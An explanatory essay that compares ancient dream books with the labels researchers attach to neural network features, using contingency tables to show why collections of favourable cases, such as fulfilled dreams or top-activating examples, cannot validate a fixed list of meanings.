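# Dream books and the labels of neural network features: what can validate a fixed list of meanings

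## What dream books and feature labels are

A dream book is a manual that pairs dream images with meanings, most often events the dream supposedly foretells. A feature label is a short description that researchers attach to part of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, to record what that part responds to or does. A typical label would be "references to legal contracts".

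A dream book and a set of feature labels are both fixed lists that pair each sign with a meaning in words. For more than two thousand years, dream books had expert compilers, paying users and many supporting stories, but none of that made their entries true. Feature labels also come with supporting examples. Comparing the two helps identify which kinds of evidence could better support such a list, and which kinds could be found just as easily for a worthless one.

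### Dream books

Each entry in a dream book has the form "if a person dreams X, then Y". A very old example is the Assyrian dream book, which scribes wrote in Akkadian on eleven clay tablets under the title *iškar Zaqīqu*, roughly "the core text of Zaqīqu", a god of dreams. Eight tablets hold the omens, and the other three hold rituals against bad dreams. According to the Penn Museum, the surviving fragments come from King Ashurbanipal's seventh-century BC library at Nineveh and are now in the British Museum. Noegel (2001), in *Dreams and Dream Interpreters in Mesopotamia and in the Hebrew Bible*, reports that about a hundred of an estimated five hundred entries survive.

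The compilers grouped the entries by themes such as flying, urinating, visiting particular towns, turning into animals and felling trees. Some entries rely on a pun. For example, a man who dreams of eating a raven (*arbu*) will have income (*irbu*). Others predict the opposite of what happens in the dream, so if a god curses a man in his dream, "his prayers will be accepted". Noegel can find no basis for some of the rest.

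The *Oneirocritica* ("The Interpretation of Dreams") is the only dream book to survive complete from Greco-Roman antiquity. Its author, Artemidorus, was a professional interpreter who lived in Ephesus and wrote in Greek. Martin Hammond, who translated it into English, thinks Artemidorus composed its five books between about AD 180 and 210, and estimates that they cover some 1,400 dreams or dream elements. Older scholarship tends to place the work a little earlier, but Peter Thonemann also dates it to around AD 200 in *An Ancient Dream Manual* (2020). Artemidorus travelled widely to collect dreams and their outcomes, and he valued that experience above book learning.

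Some of his entries are as simple as the Assyrian ones ("cabbages have no good function in dreams"), but many depend on who is dreaming. Mavroudi (2002), in *A Byzantine Book on Dream Interpretation*, quotes the entry on crucifixion in full. The dream is good for sailors, because a cross, like a ship, is made of wood and nails. It is also good for a poor man, because a crucified man hangs high up and feeds many birds. A rich man should expect harm, because the crucified hang naked and lose their flesh, while a slave can expect freedom. These entries have the form "if a person of kind P dreams X, then Y", so a reader cannot look up the outcome without knowing P.

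The most popular manual in medieval Europe was the *Somniale Danielis*, the dream book of the prophet Daniel. It lists dream images alphabetically, with a sentence or so for each. Cappozzo (2020), in *The Transmission of the Somniale Danielis, from Latin to Vernacular Italian*, traces its structure to Greek manuscripts of the early fourth century and dates the first Latin translation most likely to the seventh. The oldest known Latin copy is from the ninth.

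Cappozzo compares Latin and Italian versions that appear side by side in the same manuscripts and finds that their meanings differ. Building an altar means the death of a priest in Latin but "damage" in Italian, while shaving one's beard means damage in Latin and death in Italian. Cappozzo explains such changes as simplification for a wider, lay readership. That explanation doesn't involve anyone checking what happened to people who had these dreams.

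The *Oneirocriticon* of Achmet is also a Greek book, though most of its content is Arabic. Mavroudi dates it between 843 and about 1075, because it has a chapter on icons, which were restored in Byzantium in 843, and its earliest manuscripts appear around 1075. The late ninth or the tenth century is most likely. Mavroudi shows that the entries derive from Islamic dream books, with Christian material replacing the Qur'an, although the compiler credited them to Indians, Persians and Egyptians. According to one entry, an emperor who dreams that his eyebrows fall out will lose his army, while a commoner who has the same dream will not be trusted with anything. The book was translated into Latin in 1176, more than three and a half centuries before Artemidorus was.

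Many of the Arabic books carry the name of Ibn Sirin, who died in 728 and, according to Mavroudi, certainly never wrote anything on the subject. His fame as an interpreter developed only during the ninth century. One of the books under his name, the *Muntakhab al-kalam* ("Selection of Statements"), dates from between the early eleventh century and 1214, and another retells a dream that a king of Castile had before a battle in 1086. The earliest surviving Muslim dream book is by Ibn Qutayba (828–889), according to M. J. Kister's *The interpretation of dreams*, an article on a rediscovered manuscript of the book. In Ibn Qutayba's version of the crucifixion dream, the dreamer will receive high rank from his sovereign, but with some harm to his faith.

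These books often agree, but their agreement isn't confirmation, because a reading can be copied from one book to the next. Artemidorus held that thick eyebrows are a good sign because women darken theirs for beauty. Hunayn ibn Ishaq translated this into Arabic in the ninth century. Al-Dinawari, a compiler who died around 1020, quoted it under Artemidorus's name, and the *Muntakhab* repeats both the reading and the reason as something that "is said". In Achmet, bushier eyebrows promise honour and victories. Mavroudi concludes that the reading went from Greek into Arabic and then back into Greek, so the four books amount to one independent source. Artemidorus also took hairless eyebrows as a sign of coming mourning, because mourners in his world shaved theirs off. The later books, written for people without that custom, leave this out.

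### Activations, neurons and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, in many steps, what text is likely to come next. At each step, the network represents the text as lists of numbers. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input, so activations vary with the text. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number in such a list.

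A feature is either a neuron or a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list that makes up an activation. To measure how far an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply each number by its weight and add up the results.

A network has far fewer neurons than there are things that matter in text, so there cannot be a separate neuron for each. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction, and these directions may overlap.

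For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Reading it along the first direction gives 1. Reading it along either of the other two gives −0.5, which becomes zero under a rule that sets negative values to zero. The readings can be wrong when features occur together. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

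In this example, the first neuron's value changes with all three features and the second's with two of them, so inspecting each neuron separately would not clearly show which features are present. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely overlap. Researchers still disagree about how much the neurons of trained language models mix unrelated concepts.

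### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions when nobody knows them beforehand. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies of SAEs and describe their usual form in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

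The encoder takes an activation h, a list of d numbers, and turns it into another list, z = f(h), of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than d. In the simplest version it multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from z alone:

ĥ = b + Dz

D is a matrix with m columns, and each column is one direction in the network's activations. The numbers in z fix how much of each direction goes into the mixture, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts f, D and b together so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the recorded activations:

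‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which Ω(z) is commonly the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets the weight of that sum.

In the two-number example, suppose the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Describing it neuron by neuron takes two nonzero numbers whose sizes add up to 1.37. Describing it with the three slanted directions takes a single number of size 1. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the second has the lower penalty. Over millions of activations, the penalty therefore moves the columns of D towards directions that can rebuild activations from a few nonzero entries.

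The penalty also makes every active feature come out somewhat too weak. If one direction of length 1 is present at strength 1, the best value for its entry in z minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this, such as TopK, which has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number K of entries for each input.

The choice of K or λ strongly affects which directions the autoencoder finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data generated from 128 known directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the directions with K at 20, and 23.4% with K at 50. With a real language model, there is no known list of directions to compare against, so a researcher could not detect a bad setting this way.

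Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can name the directions. Two sets of directions that rebuild the activations equally well, with equally sparse lists, have the same loss, even if a person could name every direction in one set and none in the other. Researchers reasonably hope that sparse directions will tend to be nameable, but training does not enforce this.

The directions also need not match the categories people use. A familiar concept may be spread over several features, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, after a feature for elephants absorbs part of a feature for animals, the animal feature may stay inactive on a text about elephants, even though the network has encoded that the text concerns an animal. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating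 an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

### Two senses of "dictionary"

Training produces a set of unlabelled directions, numbered 1 to m. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a phrase for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the phrase as a hypothesis. It can be about what activates the feature or about how the feature affects the network's output. For example, "French text" may mean that the feature becomes active when the network reads French, or that increasing its activation leads the network to write French, and either can be true without the other.

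Researchers call the columns of D a dictionary, which is confusing because the list of phrases used to label the features looks much more like an ordinary dictionary. Either can be wrong without the other. D is a poor dictionary if it reconstructs the activations badly or misses structure in them. The labels can be false even if D is flawless. If we swapped the correct labels of two features, such as "French text" and "legal contracts", both would become wrong, but the loss would not change because the labels are not part of its calculation. A good reconstruction score for an SAE is therefore no evidence that the labels later attached to its features are correct.

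The comparison with dream books concerns the list of labels. Dream books have no counterpart to D. Their compilers started from images that already had names, such as a beard or an altar, and added the consequences of dreaming about them. An interpretability researcher starts from an unnamed quantity that a computer can measure repeatedly on any text.

A label can take the same if-then form as a dream-book entry, in either direction. It can say "if a text is about legal contracts, this feature is active", in which case a contract that doesn't activate the feature counts against it. It can also say "if this feature is active, the text is about legal contracts", in which case a strong response to a cake recipe counts against it. Testing either version requires first deciding how high the activation must be and which texts are about contracts. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a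 label as weak when it consists only of selected texts that activate the feature. Such a selection leaves out any contracts that don't activate the feature, so it can't reveal counterexamples to the first version.

The Assyrian entry about the god's curse is harder to test. A man who had the dream and whose prayers then failed would seem to refute it, but the entry does not specify which prayers it covers or how long he should wait, so a defender can always say he was impatient. Before anyone counts the examples in favour of an entry or a label, then, they need to settle what observation would show it to be wrong.

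## Collected cases: dreams recorded with their outcomes

Defenders of dream books have often said that the entries began as notes of what happened to people after their dreams, and that over generations these notes grew into a manual. Case-matching means supporting an entry with remembered instances in which both the dream and the stated outcome occurred.

There is little sign that Mesopotamian scribes based their entries on collected cases. Artemidorus did collect cases, for many years by his own account, so his book is the better place to see how much matching dreams with outcomes can establish.

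### How scribes filled the omen lists

The Assyrian dream book belonged to a larger body of omen lists, which also covered the sky, the organs of sacrificed sheep, abnormal births and people's physical appearance. Some entries came from puns, as with the raven and the income. Others depend on a likeness, so water inside a sheep's gall bladder means that a flood will come. Scribes also seem to have filled out sets. In one group of omens, a red Venus with an east wind means a good harvest, a black Venus with a south wind means the anger of the god Enlil, and a white Venus with a north wind means drought. Recording striking coincidences would be unlikely to produce one colour for each wind.

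Some entries in Mesopotamian omen lists describe things that nobody can have seen. Book and Sword's *Rochberg on Omens*, a post on a historian's blog, cites the sun appearing at midnight and a lunar eclipse that crosses the moon from west to east. Mesopotamian scholars knew the sky too well to expect either. Scribes may have generated such entries mechanically to cover every combination of left and right, the four directions and the three watches of the night.

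In a 2009 article that the blog quotes, Francesca Rochberg, a historian of Mesopotamian science, argues against dividing the lists into observed omens and schematic ones, which scribes invented to complete a pattern. No ancient source marks an entry as impossible or absurd, so that judgement is ours. Rochberg takes a phenomenon's place in a standard list as evidence that the scribes thought it possible, given what they believed they knew. The diviner then reasoned from the whole list as a body of knowledge. The blog's author compares the impossible cases to exam questions, which let a scholar apply a general rule without being distracted by experience. Mesopotamian scribes usually wrote down results but not the rules behind them.

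If Rochberg is right, we can't find tested entries by deleting the impossible ones, because an entry about something ordinary, such as felling a tree, could have come from the same kind of rule.

The scribes certainly observed the signs. For centuries, astronomers in Babylon kept diaries that recorded the nightly positions of the planets alongside the price of barley, the level of the Euphrates and political news, including Alexander's defeat of Darius III. Historians have not been able to show that scribes arrived at the outcome in an omen by noticing what tended to follow the sign. Scholars disagree about how empirical the omens were. The received view denies that they were empirical, and *Globalization of Ancient Knowledge* argues against almost all of that view's major claims.

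Unlike a collection of fulfilled omens, the diaries record the sky whether or not anything notable followed, and prices and battles whether or not an omen preceded them.

### Artemidorus and the market diviners

Artemidorus, in *On the Interpretation of Dreams* (the *Oneirocritica*), complains that his recent predecessors mostly copied one another. He says that he obtained every book on the subject. He also spent years with the diviners of the marketplace, whom respectable people dismissed as beggars and buffoons, "to hear about old dreams and their outcomes", because he thought there was no other way to get the training.

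Artemidorus went to cities and festivals in Greece, Asia, Italy and the larger islands to collect dreams. Binghamton University's *Artemidorus' Interpretation of Dreams* quotes a later preface in which he again stresses how diligently he collected them at the great religious festivals. According to Hammond, interpreters set up stalls at these events, and Artemidorus mentions an occasion when a group of them were swapping stories.

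This was a serious effort, but a very selective way to learn about dreams. The dreams were old when Artemidorus heard them, so the tellers already knew the outcomes. A man who dreamed of an egg and then had an ordinary month had little to tell, and an interpreter who heard about it had little reason to repeat it to a colleague. Weber notes that Artemidorus names his sources in only a few cases, so a reader usually can't trace a story back to the dreamer.

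Book 5 contains 95 dreams with their outcomes. Artemidorus compiled it for his son, who was training as an interpreter, and promised "a bare statement of the outcome as it actually happened". In one case, a slave dreamed that he had three penises. His master freed him, and he went from one name to three, because a freed slave took two names from his former owner. In another, a man dreamed he heard someone say that his staff was broken, and he fell ill and became paralysed. While paralysed, he dreamed that the staff was broken, and he recovered at once. Artemidorus explains that the staff stood for the man's bodily strength in the first dream, and that the second dream meant he would no longer need a support.

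Artemidorus wrote these explanations after he knew the outcomes, so no outcome could count against an interpretation. If the man had died after the second dream, the case would have been just as good, and its explanation easier to write.

Simon Price (1986) and Daniel Harris-McCoy (2012) compared Artemidorus to the Empiricists, a school of Greek physicians who had little interest in theories about the causes of disease. The Empiricists observed symptoms and outcomes, compared them and compiled the results. Scott (2022), in *The Body, Experience, and the History of Dream-Science in Artemidorus’ Oneirocritica*, goes further and argues that Artemidorus wanted to show what this method could do for dreams. A dream image might have many meanings, and recorded experience was supposed to narrow them down without a theory of why the image meant anything. Scott also thinks Artemidorus borrowed some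 of the manner of technical writing to look scientifically credible.

The parallel with Empiricist medicine seems to describe accurately what Artemidorus was trying to do, and it is reasonable to learn that a treatment works before knowing why. But the method depends on which patients the physician records. An Empiricist who recorded only the patients who took a remedy and recovered would have had the same problem as Artemidorus.

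In at least one place, Artemidorus comes close to making a real comparison. Some interpreters held that a particular sexual dream about one's mother foretold death. He replies that he has seen sick men regularly die after this dream, while healthy men go on to live in comfort. But sick men die more often than healthy men whatever they dream, so he needed to compare the sick men who had this dream with sick men who had not.

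The same difficulty affects Artemidorus's account of seven pregnant women who each dreamed of giving birth to a snake. The priest's wife had a son who became a priest, the prophet's daughter had a son who became a prophet, and the slave's son became a runaway slave. Artemidorus explains these outcomes by saying, respectively, that snakes play a part in secret rites, are sacred to Apollo, and don't travel in a straight line. But a priest's wife was presumably more likely than most women to have a son who became a priest, and a free woman's son could not become a runaway slave because he was not a slave.

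### Quintus's argument from long observation

The idea that observation could produce an art of divination was already old. Cicero had set out the case for and against it in 44 BC in *On Divination* (translated by William Armistead Falconer, 1923), a dialogue in two books. His brother Quintus defends divination in the first, and Cicero, under his first name, Marcus, replies in the second.

Quintus wants to judge divination by its results, not its causes. He compares it to medicine. Nobody can tell him why scammony root is a purgative or why the aristolochia plant works against snakebite, but he has seen that they work, and that is enough for him. He says that people have likewise watched for signs over a very long time and recorded almost countless instances in which the same signs came before the same results. The Babylonians, he adds, claimed to have records covering 470,000 years. He grants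 that diviners make mistakes, but so do doctors and ships' pilots, and nobody concludes that medicine and navigation are worthless.

Quintus makes the argument from long observation mainly for entrails, lightning, portents and the stars. He puts dreams in a separate category of "natural" divination, in which the soul perceives things for itself while the body sleeps, and he supports that category with stories. One is about the Carthaginian general Hamilcar, who was besieging Syracuse when a voice in his sleep told him he would dine in the city the next day. The Syracusans captured him the next day and carried him in. Marcus later applies the argument to dreams as well, in order to reject it. That seems fair, since interpreters like Artemidorus did defend dream-reading this way.

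### Cicero's replies

Marcus takes one of his examples from a book on dreams by the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A man dreamed of an egg hanging from the cords of his bed. A diviner told him treasure was buried under the bed, and the man dug and found gold surrounded by silver. He sent the diviner some of the silver, and the diviner asked whether he would get none of the yolk, meaning the gold.

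Marcus then asks whether anyone else ever dreamed of an egg and, if so, why only this man found a treasure. Chrysippus's story mentions no other people who had this dream, and without them we cannot tell how reliable the sign is.

In his other main reply, Marcus questions whether the supposed records could exist at all. Astronomers could observe the planets because they follow an orderly course, but dreams vary endlessly and can be about anything, however absurd. He doubts that anyone could remember them all, let alone write down what followed each one. He adds that the same dream has different consequences for different people, and even for the same person at different times. His opponents nevertheless treat one dream that came true as evidence for countless others that did not. He contrasts this with how people treat a known liar, whom they disbelieve even when he tells the truth.

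The practical part of this objection is weaker than it looks. The entry on eggs could be tested without recording every dream, by comparing a few hundred people who dreamed of eggs with a few hundred who did not. His point about the missing failures is much harder to answer. He had asked earlier how often anyone pays attention to dreams or remembers them, and a forgotten dream can't count against an entry.

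Marcus also doubts the stories themselves. He says that they are other people's dreams and that some may be invented, and he asks who will vouch for them. He adds that he has recently stopped working at night and started taking afternoon naps, but has not had a single prophetic dream despite the extra sleep.

### Counting all four groups

Suppose a dream book says that anyone who dreams of an egg will receive unexpected money within a month. Suppose also that 100 of a town's 1,000 people dream of an egg, and that 5% of the town receives unexpected money in the following month, regardless of what they dreamed.

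| | Received money | Received none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamed of an egg | a = 5 | b = 95 | 100 |
| Did not dream of an egg | c = 45 | d = 855 | 900 |

The share of egg-dreamers who received money is a/(a + b), and the share of everyone else who did is c/(c + d). The useful quantity is the difference between them:

a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here the difference is 5/100 − 45/900, or 5% − 5%, which is zero, so knowing that a neighbour dreamed of an egg does not help predict whether the neighbour will receive money.

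A collector in this town can still gather five true stories of people who dreamed of an egg and received money. Such stories can make people believe the two are linked, which psychologists call an illusory correlation.

Marcus asks a good question about the other egg-dreamers, who are counted in b, but b alone isn't enough. If the collector tracked down all 95 disappointed dreamers, he would know that 5% of egg dreams came before money, but not whether 5% was high or low. For that he needs c and d, the people who did not dream of an egg. In the passage about the treasure, Marcus doesn't ask how many people found treasure without dreaming of eggs.

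The same five stories could come from towns with very different facts. Here are three invented towns of 1,000 people each. The first is the town described above.

| Town | a | b | c | d | Egg-dreamers who received money | Others who received money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 5 | 95 | 45 | 855 | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Egg dreams favourable | 5 | 20 | 39 | 936 | 20% | 4% | +16 points |
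| Egg dreams unfavourable | 5 | 245 | 45 | 705 | 2% | 6% | −4 points |

In the last town, people who dream of eggs are only a third as likely as others to receive money, so the dream is a bad sign there. Someone who collected only fulfilled dreams would record the same five stories in each of the three towns.

Recording some of the failures may not help much either. Suppose all five lucky dreamers in the first town tell their stories, but only five of the other 95 do. A collector who writes down every story he hears will have ten egg dreams, half of which came true, although the real rate is 5%.

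An interpreter can also remove failures from the count by deciding that those dreams were never predictive. Artemidorus thought that many dreams merely reflect the dreamer's body or preoccupations, and Hammond imagines him telling such a client "You ate too much". Hall (2023) argues that one main task of Artemidorus's interpreter was to use knowledge of the dreamer to separate the internal parts of a dream from the external part. This distinction might be reasonable if the interpreter made it before knowing the outcome. If he makes it afterwards, he can attribute a man's dream of an egg to his dinner because the man received nothing, and so exclude him from b.

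### Like with like

Even a complete table can mislead if it mixes different sorts of people, as Artemidorus's sick men illustrate. Suppose there are 200 sick men and 800 healthy ones, and that half of the sick and 2.5% of the healthy die within the year. Suppose also that 40 men in each group have a certain dream, so that it is more common among the sick, and that the dream does not affect anyone's chance of dying.

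Then 20 of the 40 sick dreamers and one of the 40 healthy dreamers die, for a total of 21 deaths among 80 dreamers, or 26%. Among the 920 men who did not have the dream, 99 die (80 sick and 19 healthy), or 11%. The difference is about 15 points, but the sick die at the same rate whether or not they had the dream, and so do the healthy.

The dream in this example carries some information, because a man who has it is more likely to be ill. Marcus mentions a claim that physicians could read signs of a patient's health from some dreams, and he finds that kind of natural connection much easier to accept than one between eggs and treasure. But someone who already knows which men are ill learns nothing more from the dream. To test an entry like Artemidorus's, we'd want separate tables for the sick and the healthy.

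### Herbs and single cases

The table also helps explain why Quintus's comparison with medicine is appealing, and where it goes wrong. Scammony acts within hours, and everybody has a rough idea of how often people need the latrine urgently without it, so c and d are in effect common knowledge. Patients who take the root and feel nothing will probably complain, so b becomes known too. A physician can learn a lot from a few cases, and scammony is in fact a strong purgative.

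Aristolochia, by contrast, is not an accepted treatment for snakebite today, and it contains acids that damage the kidneys. Many people survive a snakebite without treatment, so some who took aristolochia would survive even if it did nothing, and those who died couldn't report that it had failed. As far as Quintus tells us, he had the same sort of evidence for both plants, and he was equally confident about them.

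Another of his arguments seems at first not to need the table. He says that even one case would establish divination if the prediction and the event agreed so closely that chance couldn't explain it. This standard is reasonable in principle. If a diviner announced in advance exactly where a treasure lay, under a bed he had never seen, and witnesses confirmed it, most people would want an explanation other than luck.

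A match is less surprising the more dreams it was picked from. Suppose a match as close as Hamilcar's has one chance in 100,000 of occurring after any given dream. In a city where 100,000 people each have one dream a night, such a match will occur once a night on average, or over 300 times a year. Marcus makes a similar point when he says that a man who shoots at a target all day will occasionally hit it. Ruling out chance with a single story therefore requires knowing roughly how many dreams did not come true, and a collection of fulfilled dreams does not include that number.

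Five true stories in which money followed a dream of an egg show that this can happen. But the entry is worth consulting only if money is more likely after the dream than without it, and fulfilled cases alone can't establish that.

Quintus expected time to make up for the weakness of individual cases. It would if the record were complete, because small accidents average out in large numbers, but not if only the fulfilled cases were kept. If the first town had a million people instead of a thousand, the collector could fill several volumes with 5,000 true stories, and the difference would still be zero. Even if the Babylonians had kept records for 470,000 years, a list of only the dreams that came true would have left b, c and d blank.

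## Collected cases: the texts that activate a feature most

Interpretability researchers usually begin with favourable cases too. To label a feature, they look at its top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset that activate it most, and describe what those inputs have in common. Because they write the label after seeing the examples, as Artemidorus did with his explanations, it will nearly always fit them.

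### How a feature gets its label

At least as early as 2014, researchers studying image-recognition networks collected the images that activated a unit most and looked through them for a common subject. Doing this by hand is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

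In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and they recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave GPT-4 these five excerpts, 320 of the 3.84 million tokens, with the activation written beside each token. GPT-4 returned a short description, which became the neuron's label.

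Using the top examples made sense because neurons tend to activate rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain little to describe. In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that Bills and colleagues got better labels from highly activating excerpts than from random ones.

Bills and colleagues scored each label by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Most of the neurons with high-scoring labels were "not very interesting", it said. It also warned that a neuron might represent many concepts, or one that people have no word for. No short phrase would describe such a neuron correctly, however carefully GPT-4 read the excerpts.

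Lee and colleagues tried to improve the labels by changing the layout of the excerpts. The original put a number after every token, which made the text hard to follow, so they replaced it with plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. Five of the researchers then rated labels without knowing which layout had produced them. The new layout raised the average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no clear difference with GPT-4. A better layout helps a weak model describe the five excerpts, but it provides no information about the other 59,995.

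Later in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied automated labelling to SAE features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a tiny language model with one layer of 512 neurons, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the labels.

### Twenty contracts

Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens of text through a model, and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. The 20 tokens with the highest activations all come from legal contracts, so the researcher labels the feature "legal contracts". But only 300 of the 1,000 active tokens come from contracts, and the million tokens include 3,000 contract tokens.

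| | In a contract | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | a = 300 | b = 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | c = 2,700 | d = 996,300 | 999,000 |

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label, and recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature:

precision = a/(a + b) = 300/1,000 = 0.30

recall = a/(a + c) = 300/3,000 = 0.10

When the feature is active, the text is not a contract seven times out of ten, and a search for contracts that uses the feature will miss nine tenths of the contract tokens. The researcher who read the top 20 saw neither problem, because all 20 came from cell a.

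The feature carries information about contracts, unlike the egg dreams in the town with no link. Contract tokens make up 30% of the active tokens but only 0.27% of the inactive ones. A dream book entry that raised the odds of its outcome a hundredfold would be a great success. But people usually read a label as a description of what the feature responds to, which is a stronger claim than an association, and here that description is wrong.

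The feature may respond to wording that imposes an obligation, such as "the tenant shall not", which would explain both errors. Such wording is common in contracts, so they fill the top 20, but it also occurs in statutes, the rules of sports clubs and the Ten Commandments, which would account for cell b. Most tokens in a contract are not part of such wording, which would account for cell c. A researcher who read some of the 700 other tokens might well find the better label.

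Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the highest-scoring GPT-2 labels for both kinds of error. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fitted the label.

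On average, 64% of the test cases that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of those that activated the neuron fitted the label. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. They built the test sets to expose mistakes, so the 50% may not hold for ordinary text. The labels they tested were the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring. One neuron with the label "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

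### Sampling beyond the top

If the researcher in the contract example had read 20 of the 1,000 active tokens at random, about 14 would have come from texts other than contracts. The chance that all 20 would have come from contracts is about two in 100 billion. Reading a small random sample of the active tokens can therefore reveal that cell b is large.

Bricken and colleagues similarly divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because they had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in the top examples but turn out to have several when weaker activations are included. One of the authors scored 412 such intervals, from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score for feature intervals was 12, where anything above 8 meant "quite interpretable".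 The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis. SAE features therefore did far better than neurons when weak activations were included, although the proposed meanings still fitted the stronger intervals better than the weaker ones.

How well a feature's label fits can depend on how strongly the feature is active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated a feature for that script. The share was 25% among tokens that barely activated the feature and 98% among those with activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations deserve more attention because they affect the model's output more, at least in a one-layer model.

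This is a fair defence of reading the top examples if the label comes with a threshold. "If the activation is above 5, the text is in Arabic script" is nearly true. But raising the threshold usually lowers recall. If the researcher with the contracts counted the feature as active only on its top 20 tokens, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would fall from 10% to 0.7%.

A wider sample also makes features harder to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that runs 10 million tokens through a model and shows a second model 40 activating excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long. They put the cost at about $200 for a million features. Labels based only on the top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but didn't fit the rest. Sampling from every tenth of the activation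 distribution sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

One label from the pipeline covers prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". The excerpts it was based on mention people who "were forced to retreat" and others who "want to quickly circle back". It's hard to tell from the label alone whether the feature covers all of this or whether the second model used one phrase to describe several unrelated things.

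Another variant adds texts on which the feature is inactive. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a language model 10 random activating phrases and 10 random non-activating ones, and ask what is present in the first group. This should prevent labels such as "English prose", which would fit both groups. But it would rarely expose the contract feature's low recall. Only 0.27% of the inactive tokens are in contracts, so 10 random ones would include a contract token less than 3% of the time. A more useful comparison would be a hard negative, an input that resembles the activating ones but does not activate the feature.

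### Neuron 221

The top examples also depend on which texts the researcher starts with. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most.

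Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about events and began with a date. In a sample of sentences from online novels, the top ones were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

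The researchers used four collections, with 624,712 sentences in total. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without being told whether it held a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

The researchers also tried random directions in BERT's activations, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated these directions. A clear pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned to use that neuron for anything.

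Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so those furthest along any direction are likely to be close to one another and share a topic. The ten northernmost villages in a country may likewise share a dialect, but "north" does not mean that dialect, because the northernmost villages in another country will speak a different one. The pattern changed with the collection because the four collections occupied different regions of BERT's activation space.

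A few odd sentences made the illusion worse. One of them, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted, however, when the researchers removed the most unusual sentences. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

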